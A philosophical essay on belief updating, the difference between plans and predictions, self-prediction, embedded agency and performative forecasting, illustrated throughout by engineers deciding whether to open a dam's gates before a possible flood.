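Shifting resembles updating because she moves each possibility forward separately. Schwarz makes the same comparison in the blog post *How to change one's mind*, and adds that people never learn anything new without their situation also changing. But shifting doesn't require the river, or what she expects of it, to change. Saturday gets closer, which McTaggart thought was the only kind of change it could undergo.

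Other philosophers deny that there is any rule for carrying such beliefs forward. Schwarz, in *Belief update*, says it is widely held that what a person should believe about her position depends only on her evidence at the time, whatever she believed about it earlier. Christopher Meacham proposes a rule of this kind. A person first works out how likely each possible world is, given what her evidence implies about the world as a whole. She then divides her credence in each world among the positions in it that she might occupy. Schwarz, in *The tyranny of the objective*, lists Meacham with Michael Titelbaum among those who give self-locating information special treatment. Titelbaum instead looks for dated claims to replace claims about "now". If the forecaster is certain that today is Tuesday, she can replace "today" with "Tuesday" and conditionalize as usual. This doesn't help while she is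 lying in bed unsure of the day.

In ordinary life these approaches mostly agree, because people remember what day it was yesterday, and that memory is part of their present evidence. They can disagree in stranger cases. Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, considers somebody whose evidence on Monday makes it very unlikely that she is a brain in a vat. By Friday she has strong evidence that there are two live copies of her brain, one of them in a vat. Given some further assumptions, her evidence on Friday makes it about 50% likely that she is the one in the vat.

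If only her present evidence matters, she should now be quite worried. If she may carry Monday's belief forward, she could stay confident that she isn't in a vat, since she almost certainly wasn't in one on Monday and nobody has put her in one since. But the brain in the vat seems to remember the same Monday, so if it reasons the same way, it will wrongly be just as confident.

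## Plans, intentions and predictions of one's own acts

By Wednesday evening the dam's engineers had dropped their plan to keep the gates shut, and the forecaster had learned something that made her stop expecting them to do so. The engineers had changed their minds about what to do, and no rule for revising or updating beliefs can determine whether they were right to.

A plan is a present commitment to act in a certain way later, while a prediction is a belief about what will happen. In Michael Bratman's account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), somebody who intends an end should also intend whatever she believes is necessary for it, and she doesn't readily reconsider her intentions. Bratman thinks that people who plan like this get more of what they want in the long run. Engineers who reconsidered their plan for the gates every hour might never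 save any water for the summer. Forecasters shouldn't hold to their forecasts in the same way. The forecaster would be reasoning badly if she kept her Monday figure on Tuesday because she had already announced it.

### The shopping list

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, imagines a man going round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose the man has "butter" on his list but buys margarine. The mistake is in what he did, so he has to change what is in his basket, and it would be silly to cross out "butter" and write "margarine" instead. If the detective has also written "butter", the mistake is in his record, and he should correct it by altering his list, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* explains.

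Philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit. A forecast ought to fit the world, whereas people try to make the world fit a plan. If the gates are open on a day when the forecaster was sure they would be shut, her forecast was wrong. If they are open because an engineer opened them by mistake, the plan to keep them shut was not wrong, and the remedy is to shut them.

Plans can still be faulty, and Anscombe makes an exception for people who fail because they were mistaken about what was possible or how to do it. If no shop in town sells butter, the fault is in the shopping list. But a man who decides on the way that he would prefer margarine can cross out "butter" without having made a mistake. So someone who abandons a plan did not necessarily have a false picture of the future. Yudkowsky's contrast between the map and the territory has no obvious place for plans, because a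 plan is more like an architect's drawing than a map.

The phrase "direction of fit" leaves some things unclear, since the world turns out differently from what somebody had in mind both when a forecast fails and when a plan fails. One suggestion is that a plan succeeds only if it helps to cause what happens. Suppose the engineers plan to open the gates at noon, but a floating tree smashes them open at eleven. A forecast that the gates would be open at noon is correct, but it seems odd to say that the engineers carried out their plan. According to the Stanford entry, however, somebody who intends to skip breakfast, and then skips it only because he forgot about it, has fulfilled his intention, though he didn't skip breakfast intentionally.

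### "I will lose on Saturday"

English often uses the same words for a plan and a forecast. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, compares a player who predicts that she will lose a match with one who decides to throw it. Either could say "I will lose on Saturday", and both expect to lose.

Anscombe used "prediction" broadly enough to include orders and expressions of intention as well as estimates of the future. She separated these by the reasons a speaker would give, rather than relying on intuition. Suppose a player says she will lose, and we ask her why. If she describes her opponent's serve, she has made an estimate. If she says that a gambler has paid her, she has expressed an intention.

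A person's intention can conflict with their prediction of what they will do. Anscombe discusses "I am not going to" as an expression of intention alongside "I am going to" as an expression of belief. For example, a man on his way to a family dinner may be determined not to lose his temper but fairly sure that he will.

Many philosophers think that intending to do something involves believing that one will do it. Paul Grice pointed out that it sounds odd to say "I intend to do it, but I might not". Donald Davidson gave the counterexample of a man who is trying to make ten carbon copies as he writes. He may be making all ten intentionally without knowing that he is. Someone who knows she is forgetful may also intend to post her bills on the way to work without believing that she will.

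The Stanford entry mentions a weaker claim that allows for these cases. It says that forming an intention makes a person more confident that she will act. Before deciding to post the bills, a forgetful woman might think it 5% likely that she will, and afterwards 60%. If the claim is right, it helps explain why making a plan can feel like changing the future. Her forecast of her own behaviour rises when she decides, though she has learned nothing about the post or the route to work.

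### When the timetable changes

People can also talk about the future in the present tense, as in "The team plays tomorrow" or "The team is playing tomorrow". Linguists call these sentences futurates. *Why Plain Futurates Are Different* (Rullmann, Huijsmans and colleagues, 2021) calls the first kind plain and the second progressive, and notes that earlier writers often treated the two as more or less equivalent.

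English speakers can use the present tense for only some future events. Goodman's *On the Semantics of Futurate Sentences* repeats examples from the linguist George Lakoff. "The Yankees play the Red Sox tomorrow" and "I get my paycheck tomorrow" are good English, but "The Yankees play well tomorrow" and "I get a cold tomorrow" are not. With "will", all four are fine. The obvious difference is that people arrange matches and paydays but don't arrange to play well or catch a cold. In the same way, "The engineers open the gates on Tuesday" sounds normal, while "The town floods on Saturday" sounds as if somebody had scheduled the flood.

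In her doctoral thesis, *The semantics of the future*, Bridget Copley argues that futurates and sentences with "will" and "going to" are all claims about every future in some selected group of possible futures. In *The Plan's the Thing*, Copley (2008) gives plans a central part in the meaning of futurates. Roughly, the speaker takes for granted that somebody, whom Copley calls a director, can ensure that the event happens, and says that the director is committed to it. For a football match, the director is the league, and the relevant futures are those in which things go as the league has arranged.

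Suppose that on Monday the league has arranged a match for Saturday, and on Wednesday it moves the match to Sunday. "The team plays on Saturday" was true on Monday and is false by Wednesday night, even though the sentence contains a date. Its truth changes because it is about the league's arrangements, which changed on Wednesday. The example resembles the kind of change Geach believed in, but the future itself didn't change, since Saturday never had a match in it.

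Suppose that on Monday one fan reads the fixture list and says "They play on Saturday", while another bets that there will be a match at the ground on Saturday. If the league then moves the match, the first fan can reasonably insist that what he said was true at the time, but the second has lost his bet.

The idea of a director doesn't easily fit every case. "The sun rises at 6:12 tomorrow" is good English, although nobody arranges sunrises. Perhaps we talk this way because sunrises are regular enough to print in a timetable. But we would correct an almanac that had the wrong time, whereas the league's fixture list helps determine when the match takes place.

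Some philosophers inspired by Anscombe think that progressive sentences reveal what a plan is. They suggest that if it is fine to say today that Kieran is visiting the zoo next Thursday, then he is already on the way to visiting it, even if he has taken no visible step. On this view, dropping the plan interrupts something already in progress. The Stanford entry raises several difficulties, including cases where it is hard to say what action is already under way, such as planning to blink at three o'clock tomorrow, which needs no preparation, or intending not to be hit by a car on the way home. Most philosophers therefore treat an intention as a state of mind. Either way, what changes when Kieran drops his plan is something about him today.

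### Why people change their plans

The engineers might have dropped their plan on Wednesday for any of three reasons:

- **New information.** They learned that the river was high, as it had been since Sunday night. If they had checked sooner, they would never have made the plan.
- **Changed circumstances.** A storm had raised the river since they made the plan, which had been a sensible one for the river as it was.
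- **Changed preferences.** They knew nothing new about the river, but had come to care less about having water in the summer, or more about people's cellars.

In the first case the engineers revise their beliefs about the river, and in the second they update them. In the third, those beliefs stay the same.

It isn't always obvious whether a plan has changed. The engineers may have intended from the start to keep the gates shut unless the river passed a red mark on the dam wall. If so, they were following their plan when they opened the gates on Wednesday, but a neighbour who had heard only that the gates would stay shut would naturally think they had changed it.

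### A hundred today or a hundred and ten tomorrow

A person's preferences can also change in a way she could have predicted from the start. Suppose she can have either £100 on day 10 or £110 on day 11. She counts money at its full value if she gets it immediately, and at 0.8 of its value if she has to wait, however long. Before day 10, she values the £100 at £80 and the £110 at £88, so she prefers the £110. On day 10, she values the £100 in full and the £110 still at £88, so she prefers the £100.

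| | £100 on day 10 | £110 on day 11 | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| On day 0 | 0.8 × 100 = 80 | 0.8 × 110 = 88 | £110 |
| On day 10 | 100 | 0.8 × 110 = 88 | £100 |

A person plans on day 0 to wait for the larger of two sums, but on day 10 she takes the smaller one. The offer has not changed, and she has learned only that day 10 has arrived, which she always knew would happen.

Impatience alone doesn't cause this reversal. If she instead multiplied the value of money by a fixed weight *w* for each day of waiting, she would compare 100*w*¹⁰ with 110*w*¹¹ on day 0, and 100 with 110*w* on day 10. In both comparisons she would prefer the £110 if *w* is more than 100/110, or about 0.91, and the £100 if *w* is less, so she would never change her mind. In the original example, any delay reduces the value of money by the same proportion, however long it is, and on day 10 that reduction still applies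 to the £110 but no longer to the £100.

Her ranking of the two payments changed, and a plan to take one of them depends on that ranking. This holds even if one says that her preferences never changed because she followed the same rule on both days.

If she knows herself well, she can predict all this on day 0. In that case, she plans to wait for the £110 but forecasts that she will take the £100. On day 10 she changes her plan but not her forecast. A friend who had believed her when she announced her plan would have to change his forecast, and he might say that her future had changed.

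Under the expected-credence rule, a person who foresees that evidence will make her more confident of something should be more confident now. The rule gives her no similar reason to adopt the preferences she foresees having on day 10. She won't have discovered by then that £100 is better than £110, so on day 0 she can reasonably try to stop herself from switching. On day 0 she prefers any sum above £100 on day 11 to £100 on day 10, which is what she would end up with if she left the choice open. She would therefore give up almost £10 of the £110 to bind herself, much as Ulysses did.

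### Predicting a choice while making it

In the money example, the person makes her forecast ten days before the final choice. Philosophers disagree about whether she can also predict her choice while she is still making it. Isaac Levi held that deliberation crowds out prediction, so that somebody who is still deciding what to do cannot assign probabilities to the acts she is choosing between. Wolfgang Spohn likewise thought decision theory should leave such probabilities out.

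One argument for this view is about betting. Suppose an engineer has a credence of 0.5 that she will open the gates this afternoon. If her credence determines how much she should bet, she should pay up to £50 for a ticket that pays £100 if she opens them. But owning the ticket gives her a new reason to open them. If she is otherwise indifferent, she should pay even £99, because she can then open the gates and collect £100. The price she would pay is therefore poor evidence of how likely she was, before the offer, to open them.

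Another argument is that she has no use for the probability. Suppose that a flood would cost the town 100 units and that opening the gates would waste summer water worth 20. On Tuesday's figures, the probability of a flood is 0.65 with the gates shut and 0.075 with them open. Her expected losses are:

- Gates shut: 0.65 × 100 = 65
- Gates open: (0.075 × 100) + 20 = 27.5

She should open them, and the calculation contains no figure for how likely she is to do so.

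James Joyce, Wlodek Rabinowicz and Alan Hájek have defended self-prediction during deliberation. The betting argument seems to show only that a bet is a bad way to measure a credence about one's own act. A hot thermometer may warm a thimbleful of water, but the water had a temperature before it was measured. A probability that is useless for one decision may also be useful for another. If the engineer has to decide before lunch whether to warn farmers downstream, it matters how likely she is to open the gates after lunch.

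If someone is certain that she will open the gates, her credence that they will stay shut is zero. The usual formula for the probability of a flood, given that they stay shut, then requires her to divide by zero. She can avoid this by imaging, which means considering what would happen in the closest situations in which the gates stay shut.

J. David Velleman's "Epistemic Freedom" (1989) gives a reason why predictions of one's own choices are special. Ordinarily, someone who could just as well assert either of two incompatible claims has no right to assert either. But an engineer deciding what to do can say "I'll open them" or "I'll leave them shut" and be right either way, as long as she will do whichever she settles on. Velleman thinks that people mistake this freedom for an openness in the future itself. He and Yudkowsky both trace a belief about the future to the way people think about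 their own predictions.

Velleman went on to treat intentions as expectations that fulfil themselves because the person wants to fulfil them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two objections to theories of this kind. Grice thought such theories would make deciding a case of "licensed wishful thinking", because the person would form a belief about her future without enough evidence. Bratman objected that if people tend to do what they expect to do, somebody who expects to trip over a step should feel some motivation to trip.

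In a draft paper for the Aristotelian Society, Hieronymi distinguishes predicting from deciding by the question each answers, and rejects the idea that people do them from different points of view. When you predict whether you will go for a walk, you use evidence to answer a question you could ask about anyone. Whether to go for a walk is a question you can settle only for yourself, using reasons such as the fresh air. She imagines neuroscientists who have put a chip in your brain and tell you that they will make you go for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them, but your prediction won't make you walk. To make you walk intentionally, they also have to make you decide to.

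So a prediction is never a decision, but Hieronymi thinks you can have both at once. Suppose your best friend is sure that you will adopt a certain child, and you trust her judgement enough to be sure too. You still haven't decided, because you don't yet see the reasons the way she expects you to. As you come to see them, you don't have to forget her prediction, and if anything, you become more confident that she knows you well.

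Hieronymi argues that a person who is deciding needs to believe only that the outcome depends on her decision, not that it is uncertain. This is her reply to an opponent who might say that anyone certain of what she will do must regard the future as closed, and so has nothing left to decide. Somebody who is sure that she will marry her partner can still decide to, because she won't marry him unless she decides to. An outcome can also be uncertain without depending on a decision. For example, a person with a genetic condition may have a 30% chance of developing a terminal illness whatever she does, so she has nothing to decide.

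Hieronymi's view goes further than Yudkowsky's, which is that a person who is deliberating does not yet know what she will decide. The adoption example is persuasive partly because you still have to do all the thinking yourself, however confident your friend is. If the friend had also told you exactly how your reasoning would go, it would be less clear what deliberating would involve. Announcing a prediction can also change the choice it is about.

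### When the plan and the prediction disagree

Matters are harder when people predict that they will do something they think they shouldn't. Hieronymi discusses Professor Procrastinate, a familiar character in this literature, who has good reason to write a review but knows from the evidence that he will put it off. He can try to change that evidence, for example by betting that he will finish on time. If he can't make himself write it, he should probably decline the invitation to review.

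Stephen White, in *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020), also argues that people may, within limits, use predictions about themselves when they deliberate. Hieronymi describes his example of Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets. In one version, Pierre reasons that he will eventually betray a friend's secret, so he may as well reveal it now and impress some popular people. In another, he reveals it now because he expects that he would otherwise blurt it out later, when it would do more harm. Pierre makes the same prediction in both versions, but White thinks he reasons badly only in the first, because there he uses his weakness as an opportunity.

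A person can plan around her own weakness without treating her future choice as fixed. If Procrastinate declines the review, he prevents the delay he predicted, so he doesn't think the delay will happen regardless of what he does. He treats his later self as somebody he can't rely on, which Hieronymi regards as an ordinary defect of the will.

### Editing a prediction of oneself

A person may not be sure whether a thought about her own future is a prediction or a plan. In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, a December 2025 post about how he copes with expecting the world to end, Yudkowsky describes a way of getting out of bed. He looks for the place in his mind that holds his next movements, puts in an image of himself getting up in a few moments, and lets the image turn into action.

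The image feels to him like a prediction, but he treats it as a plan because he uses it to control his body. He therefore thinks he may edit it without lying to himself. He does not try to believe that he is more likely to get up than past experience suggests, and he does not accept that being self-fulfilling is a reason to adopt a belief. To stay sane, he likewise refuses to let what he calls his internal script include an image of himself breaking down.

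If Yudkowsky pictures himself getting up and then stays in bed, we can ask, as in Anscombe's example, whether the mistake was in the picture or in what he did. He should correct the picture if it was a prediction, but get up if it was a plan. But he says that the part of his mind that produces these images learns partly from past experience, as a forecaster does. So the images may work as plans even though his brain produces them in something like the way it produces predictions.

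Yudkowsky denies that this reveals anything deep about planning. He thinks evolution happened to reuse some of the brain's predictive machinery to control movement, and he rejects active inference, a theory that treats action as a way of making predictions come true. He notes that the chess computer Deep Blue kept prediction and planning separate and played well. That is good evidence that a planner need not confuse the two, but a planner may still need both for the same act. For example, an engineer deciding on Wednesday how far to open one gate may have to predict whether she will open another on Thursday, and on Thursday she will have to decide whether to open it.

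The only evidence in the post is Yudkowsky's own introspection. He says that he rarely uses the trick and expects hardly any readers to recognise what he describes. But if some thoughts about the future work this way, they complicate his earlier diagnosis of people who think they will never get tenure. "I'll never get tenure" may be partly a forecast and partly a script that keeps them from applying for jobs. Someone who replaces it with "I'm going to get tenure" may have adopted a new plan as well as a new prediction, and so changed more than her beliefs, though she still has not changed a dated event.

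### Does the future cause the act?

Plans can make causes seem to run backwards, because people act for the sake of things that haven't happened yet. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who studies the theory of agents, wrote in his essay *Saving Time* that "agency is time travel" and described an agent as "a mechanism through which the future is able to affect the past". An agent works out what would follow from each possible action and chooses on that basis, so in his view the consequence causes the action. He accepts that the action comes first in the ordinary physical sense.

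One reply is that the agent's present model of the future causes her action. A thermostat set to 20 degrees in a room at 15 turns on the heating because the room is too cold now. It would do so even if an open window on a freezing night kept the room from ever reaching 20 degrees. A thermostat makes no predictions, but the same is true of people who do. If an unforeseen storm had flooded the town on Saturday in spite of the open gates, the engineers would still have opened them on Wednesday. They acted on what they believed on Wednesday about Saturday, and they would have believed it even if it had been false.

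A defender of Garrabrant can answer that the engineers' beliefs were not accidental. If open gates did not lower rivers, experienced engineers would know that and would not have opened them, so their action does depend on what its consequences would be. This seems true, but it doesn't require any influence from Saturday. The engineers learned from past years how gates affect rivers, and the same facts about water that shaped their beliefs also shaped the outcome. Similarly, an astronomer books a flight to see an eclipse because of what she has calculated from past observations, and the eclipse depends on the same motions of the Moon.

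Prevention is an even harder case for Garrabrant's description. The engineers opened the gates on Wednesday because they feared a flood on Saturday, but a flood that never happened can't have caused their action. Garrabrant could say that the dry Saturday caused it instead, but the engineers chose it by comparing a dry Saturday with a flooded one. Only the dry Saturday happened, but on Wednesday they had thoughts about both.

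## Agents and predictors inside the world they predict

The engineers' thoughts about Saturday, and any forecast they had read, were part of what was happening in the valley on Wednesday. People easily forget this because they tend to leave themselves out when they picture the future. Yudkowsky thinks talk of changing the future comes from this omission.

### Leaving oneself out

He contrasts two views of an agent. On what he calls the Cartesian view, a boundary separates the agent's mind from the world, and the agent acts on the world from outside. On the naturalistic view, the agent is a physical part of the world, continuous with the rest of it.

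An engineer who takes the Cartesian view treats everything except herself as one system. When she opens the gates, that system's future-in-isolation changes, but in a deterministic world the future-in-isolation of the whole, including her, does not. Yudkowsky compares this to a toy box, which gets heavier when somebody puts toys in it, although the universe gains nothing.

He prefers the naturalistic view partly because it is simpler, and partly because people get strange results when they explain their own situation differently from everyone else's. His main reason is that the Cartesian view is false. If you drop an anvil on your skull, it will smash through the matter that does your thinking. A strict Cartesian might predict that the anvil would dent the floor, but not that it would end her ability to plan.

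This is a good argument against the Cartesian view, but it doesn't show that people speak of changing the future because they hold that view. The neighbours, who did nothing to the river, say on Wednesday evening that the future has changed. They omit the engineers, rather than themselves, from the world they predict.

### Interventions and the diagram of everything

Yudkowsky finds a similar boundary in the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his theory of causal diagrams. In a diagram of the dam, arrows run from the snowpack to the engineers' decision, from the decision to the gates, and from both the snowpack and the gates to the flood.

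We can use the diagram to work out what to expect on learning that the gates are open, or what to expect if somebody from outside the diagram opens them, which Pearl calls an intervention. To calculate the effect of an intervention, we erase the arrow from the engineers' decision to the gates and set the gates to "open". The minister who ordered the gates open without knowing about the snow was intervening in this sense.

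The minister counts as an outsider only because the diagram leaves out his reasons. Suppose he gave the order because a farmer had telephoned him about deep snow in the hills. His order is then also evidence about the snow, and a correct diagram has to include him and the farmer. To predict what would happen if somebody else controlled his order, we have to leave that person outside the larger diagram. Yudkowsky argues that a diagram of the whole universe, with every possible experimenter in it, would make only one prediction, because nobody could intervene from outside it.

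Interventions can be real even though the people who make them are part of the world. An intervention needs only a boundary that somebody has drawn for a purpose. A researcher who tosses a coin to decide which patients get a medicine is as much a part of the physical world as the patients are. Her toss is still an intervention on their treatment if the causes of the coin's landing have no other connection with their recovery, which can be true in a deterministic universe. Yudkowsky can accept this, since he thinks one part of a deterministic world can control another.

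We can also erase an arrow from a diagram of everything, at least on paper. Nobody could carry out the corresponding experiment, but we could still use the diagram to work out what would have happened if the gates had stayed shut. Under Lewis's rule for counterfactuals, a small violation of the laws of nature replaces the outside experimenter. So Yudkowsky's argument allows both experiments and counterfactuals, and rules out only an agent who stands outside the whole world and switches it from one course to another.

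### Alexei and Emmy

An agent who has to draw the boundary around herself has a harder task. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with two characters. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself.

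Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to affect, so she can't assume several things that Alexei can:

- That the world affects her only through known channels. A blow to the head is not a picture on a screen.
- That she can hold an exact model of the world. Such a model would have to include her, and therefore the model itself.
- That she will stay the same. She can alter her own way of thinking, and not always for the better.
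- That her parts are different from the rest of the world. They can break, or work against each other.

The second difficulty affects how Emmy learns. In the standard Bayesian picture, a person starts with a list of complete possible worlds and rules some out as evidence comes in. Emmy can't hold even one complete world in her head, so the true one isn't on her list. Demski and Garrabrant warn that her credences may then swing back and forth forever and may be poorly calibrated. A forecaster can still obey the expected-credence rule for tomorrow's gauge reading, but that doesn't guarantee she will approach the truth.

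Choosing is also hard to describe from inside the world. Alexei can treat the game as a function that gives a result for each sequence of buttons, and pick the sequence with the best result. Emmy will take only one action, and which one she takes is itself a fact about her world. Demski and Garrabrant show how this can go wrong with a computer program that chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill and can reason about its own code. The program looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". It takes the five if it finds a proof of such a statement with x greater than y, and otherwise takes the ten.

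One would expect it to take the ten, but if it searches for long enough, it takes the five. Let P be the statement "if the program takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0". Then:

1. If there were a proof of P, the program would find it and take the five.
2. P would then be true. The program would get 5, and in standard logic an "if" statement counts as true when its condition is false, as "it takes the ten" would be.
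3. So a proof of P would make P true, and this fact is itself provable.
4. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, whenever it is provable that a proof of P would make P true, P is provable.
5. So there is a proof of P, and the program finds it and takes the five.

The program would have got ten dollars by taking the ten. It goes wrong because "if" in standard logic doesn't express what would happen. A person who knows she will take the ten can still imagine taking the five by thinking only about the money. If she also thinks about herself, she may conclude something absurd, such as that she would have to be blind to take the five, but she still takes the ten.

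The right answer is obvious to readers because whoever wrote the problem has already divided the world into an agent and everything else. Demski and Garrabrant call this division "most of the work". We can easily draw such a boundary around the engineers when we ask what difference they made, but a program has no general method for drawing one around itself.

One remedy is to make the program occasionally act at random, intervening on itself to learn what each action leads to. But it can learn the wrong lesson this way. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who is an excellent judge of character. The interviewer may not foresee a single random theft, or may think it not worth punishing, but won't hire someone whose policy is to steal. An applicant who learned from random thefts would therefore conclude that stealing is profitable.

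Recent formal work tries to model ideal agents as part of their worlds. It usually starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a learner that considers every computable environment. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as a Cartesian dualist because the model assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite the agent's way of choosing. The paper studies versions of AIXI that try to explain their own actions by the same rules as their observations. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this direct approach fails. The paper considers the worst case because it is hard to guarantee anything useful about the actions.

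*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also models a universe that generates both the agent's actions and its observations. The agent estimates the results of an action by conditioning on it. The forecaster learned about the snow from the engineers' decision in the same way, but philosophers disagree about whether an agent should treat its own choice as evidence like this.

### Forecasts that affect what they are about

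A forecaster is part of the world she predicts, so her forecasts can affect it. Demski and Garrabrant imagine somebody who wants to map the final route of a road that is still under construction. The builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong, so "different maps create different worlds". The map and the road are still separate things, but correcting the map changes the road's route, whereas correcting Korzybski's map would not change where Dresden is.

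The river doesn't respond to forecasts, but people do. Let p be the probability that a forecaster announces for some event, and suppose she knows how likely the event will be once people have heard her. Her announcement is consistent if that probability is also p. The town might respond in any of these ways:

- **Self-reinforcing.** She announces the probability that the hardware shop will run out of sandbags by Friday. The higher it is, the more people rush to buy them, and the actual probability is 0.1 + 0.8p.
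- **Self-undermining.** She announces the probability of a flood. The higher it is, the more likely the engineers are to open the gates, and the actual probability is 0.9 − 0.8p.
- **Contrarian.** She announces the probability that a certain gatekeeper will open a small sluice at noon. He dislikes forecasters, so he opens it if she announces less than 0.5 and leaves it shut otherwise.

| Announced | Sandbags run out | Town floods | Sluice opens |
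|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0 |

Solving p = 0.1 + 0.8p for the sandbags and p = 0.9 − 0.8p for the flood gives 0.5 in both cases. No number is consistent for the gatekeeper, because the actual probability is always 0 or 1, and he makes an announcement of either one false.

The forecaster might look for the consistent number by trial and error on paper. If she starts with 0.9 for the sandbags, the actual probability would be 0.82. If she then tries 0.82, it would be 0.756, and repeating this gradually brings her to 0.5. For the flood, she jumps from 0.9 to 0.18, then to 0.756, then to 0.295, but she still ends up at 0.5. If the engineers responded a little more strongly, so that the actual probability was 1 − p, she would alternate between 0.9 and 0.1 forever, even though 0.5 would be consistent.

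### The 1954 results

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people who hear a forecast can act in ways that make it false. In two separate papers in 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and Herbert Simon, proved that some forecasts can be accurate even though they influence the outcome. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, describes both proofs as applications of fixed-point theorems, which state when a function must leave some value unchanged.

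Let f(p) be the actual probability of an event after a forecaster announces p, and suppose f is continuous, meaning it never jumps. Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the difference f(p) − p is at least zero when p = 0 and at most zero when p = 1. A continuous quantity can't change sign without passing through zero, so f(p) = p for some announcement p.

This argument doesn't apply to the gatekeeper because his response jumps at 0.5. A large group's response is less likely to jump. Suppose a thousand contrarian gatekeepers each change their minds at a different announcement, with the thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1. If she announces that a share p of them will open their sluices, about 1 − p will, so she can correctly announce that half will. Continuity is therefore a more reasonable assumption about an electorate than about a single gatekeeper.

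Perdomo shows that a forecaster doesn't need continuity if she sometimes chooses her forecast at random. For example, she can toss a coin each day to choose between announcing 0.49 and 0.50. The gatekeeper opens the sluice only when she announces 0.49, so it opens on about half of all days. Anyone who rounds her forecasts to the nearest tenth will find her well calibrated, but anyone who checks the two forecasts separately will find both badly calibrated. Perdomo's algorithms similarly pass tests that treat nearly equal forecasts nearly alike. They don't need to know in advance how people respond, because they learn it from past forecasts and outcomes.

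### When the consistent forecast is the worst one

Machine learning researchers call predictions "performative" when they influence what they predict. *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Perdomo and colleagues, defines two standards for them. A forecast is stable if no other forecast would have fitted the resulting outcomes better. It is optimal if it has the smallest error when each forecast is judged on the outcomes it would itself bring about.

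In the sandbag example, the stable forecast has the largest expected error of any she could announce. If she announces 0.5, the shop runs out half the time, so no other number would have fitted those outcomes better and her forecast is stable. Suppose we measure her error as the squared difference between her forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the shop runs out and 0 if it doesn't. Announcing 0.5 always gives an error of 0.25. If she announces 1, the shop runs out with probability 0.9, and her expected error is only 0.1. Announcing 0 also gives an expected error of 0.1.

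The opposite is true for the flood. Announcing 0.5 gives an error of 0.25, and any other number gives a larger expected error. If she announces that a flood is certain, its probability falls to 0.1, and her expected error is 0.9.

Stable forecasts can also be bad in more realistic models. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the usual methods for finding a stable forecast lead to the one with the greatest error. Perdomo proves that calibrated forecasts of this kind are stable but can have the greatest possible error. Optimality is harder to check from past records because, as *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) points out, it depends on what people would have done if the forecaster had announced something else.

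Minimizing prediction error can be a bad goal. A forecaster whose employer pays her for accuracy has a reason to announce that sandbags will certainly run out, because the announcement makes a shortage more likely. A flood warning is most useful if it leads people to prevent the flood, even though the warning then looks wrong. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) makes this point about disease forecasts, which can seem wrong afterwards largely because people acted on them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that doctors often predict an illness in order to prevent it.

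The forecaster can avoid much of the difficulty by stating her assumptions. "If the gates stay shut, a flood is 65% likely" can be correct whether or not the engineers then open the gates.

### Influencing an event without changing it

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, says that making such a prediction can "change reality". This is true if "change" means an ordinary change from one time to another. The field mostly studies repeated predictions, and people may behave differently this year because of last year's predictions.

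A forecast of a single event can help determine what happens, but it doesn't change that event. Suppose a forecaster announces on Monday that a flood on Saturday is 90% likely, engineers open the gates because of the announcement, and Saturday is dry. The announcement is then one of the causes of the dry Saturday, just as the gate motors are.

Her 90% may have been a good estimate of what would happen if she said nothing. But under the rule 0.9 − 0.8p, announcing it makes the actual probability 0.18. If she meant 90% as her forecast all things considered, it was wrong as soon as people heard it, because she had ignored the effect of her own announcement, and not because the future later changed.

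Sometimes more than one forecast would come true if announced. If a gatekeeper does whatever he hears he will do, the forecaster can control him by choosing which prediction to announce. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the person being predicted also has control over the forecaster, because he chooses how to respond to predictions. If he decides always to do the opposite of what he hears he will do, nobody can both predict him accurately and tell him the prediction.

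### A box that defeats predictions

*Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) shows that even in a deterministic world, where everything a machine does follows from the past, a very simple machine could act contrary to a prediction it is given. For example, a box with a red light and a green light could flash red when somebody enters the prediction that it will flash green, and green when somebody enters red. The box follows a fixed rule, and anybody who can program could build one.

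Suppose we connect the box to Laplace's imaginary intelligence, which knows the whole state of the world and its laws. If determinism is true, the intelligence should be able to work out what the box will do. But the box does the opposite of whatever prediction the intelligence enters.

The box doesn't create a contradiction, because either the prediction is wrong or the box breaks down. The difficulty arises because the prediction helps cause the flash. To predict the colour, the intelligence first has to predict what it will enter, and as soon as it has an answer, it has a reason to enter something else. As with the gatekeeper, no announcement is consistent with the outcome. Faster calculation doesn't help, because the box waits until it has the prediction. In a different version, which the philosopher Michael Scriven discussed in 1965, the machine itself works out what the predictor will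 say, so it matters which of them calculates faster.

An observer who enters nothing into the box doesn't have this problem. If she knows that the intelligence is about to enter "green", she can write "red" on a piece of paper and be right. Even the intelligence can know that entering "green" will make the box flash red, but it can't enter a true prediction.

Ismael also denies that determinism implies that a perfect predictor could exist inside the world. No matter how much a predictor has learned about the past, its information is compatible with different futures, because something it doesn't know about might still arrive from further away, such as starlight that keeps a woman outdoors. To rule this out, the predictor would need to know that nothing exists beyond what it has already found. Relativity strengthens this argument, because no signal can arrive before the light to warn the predictor.

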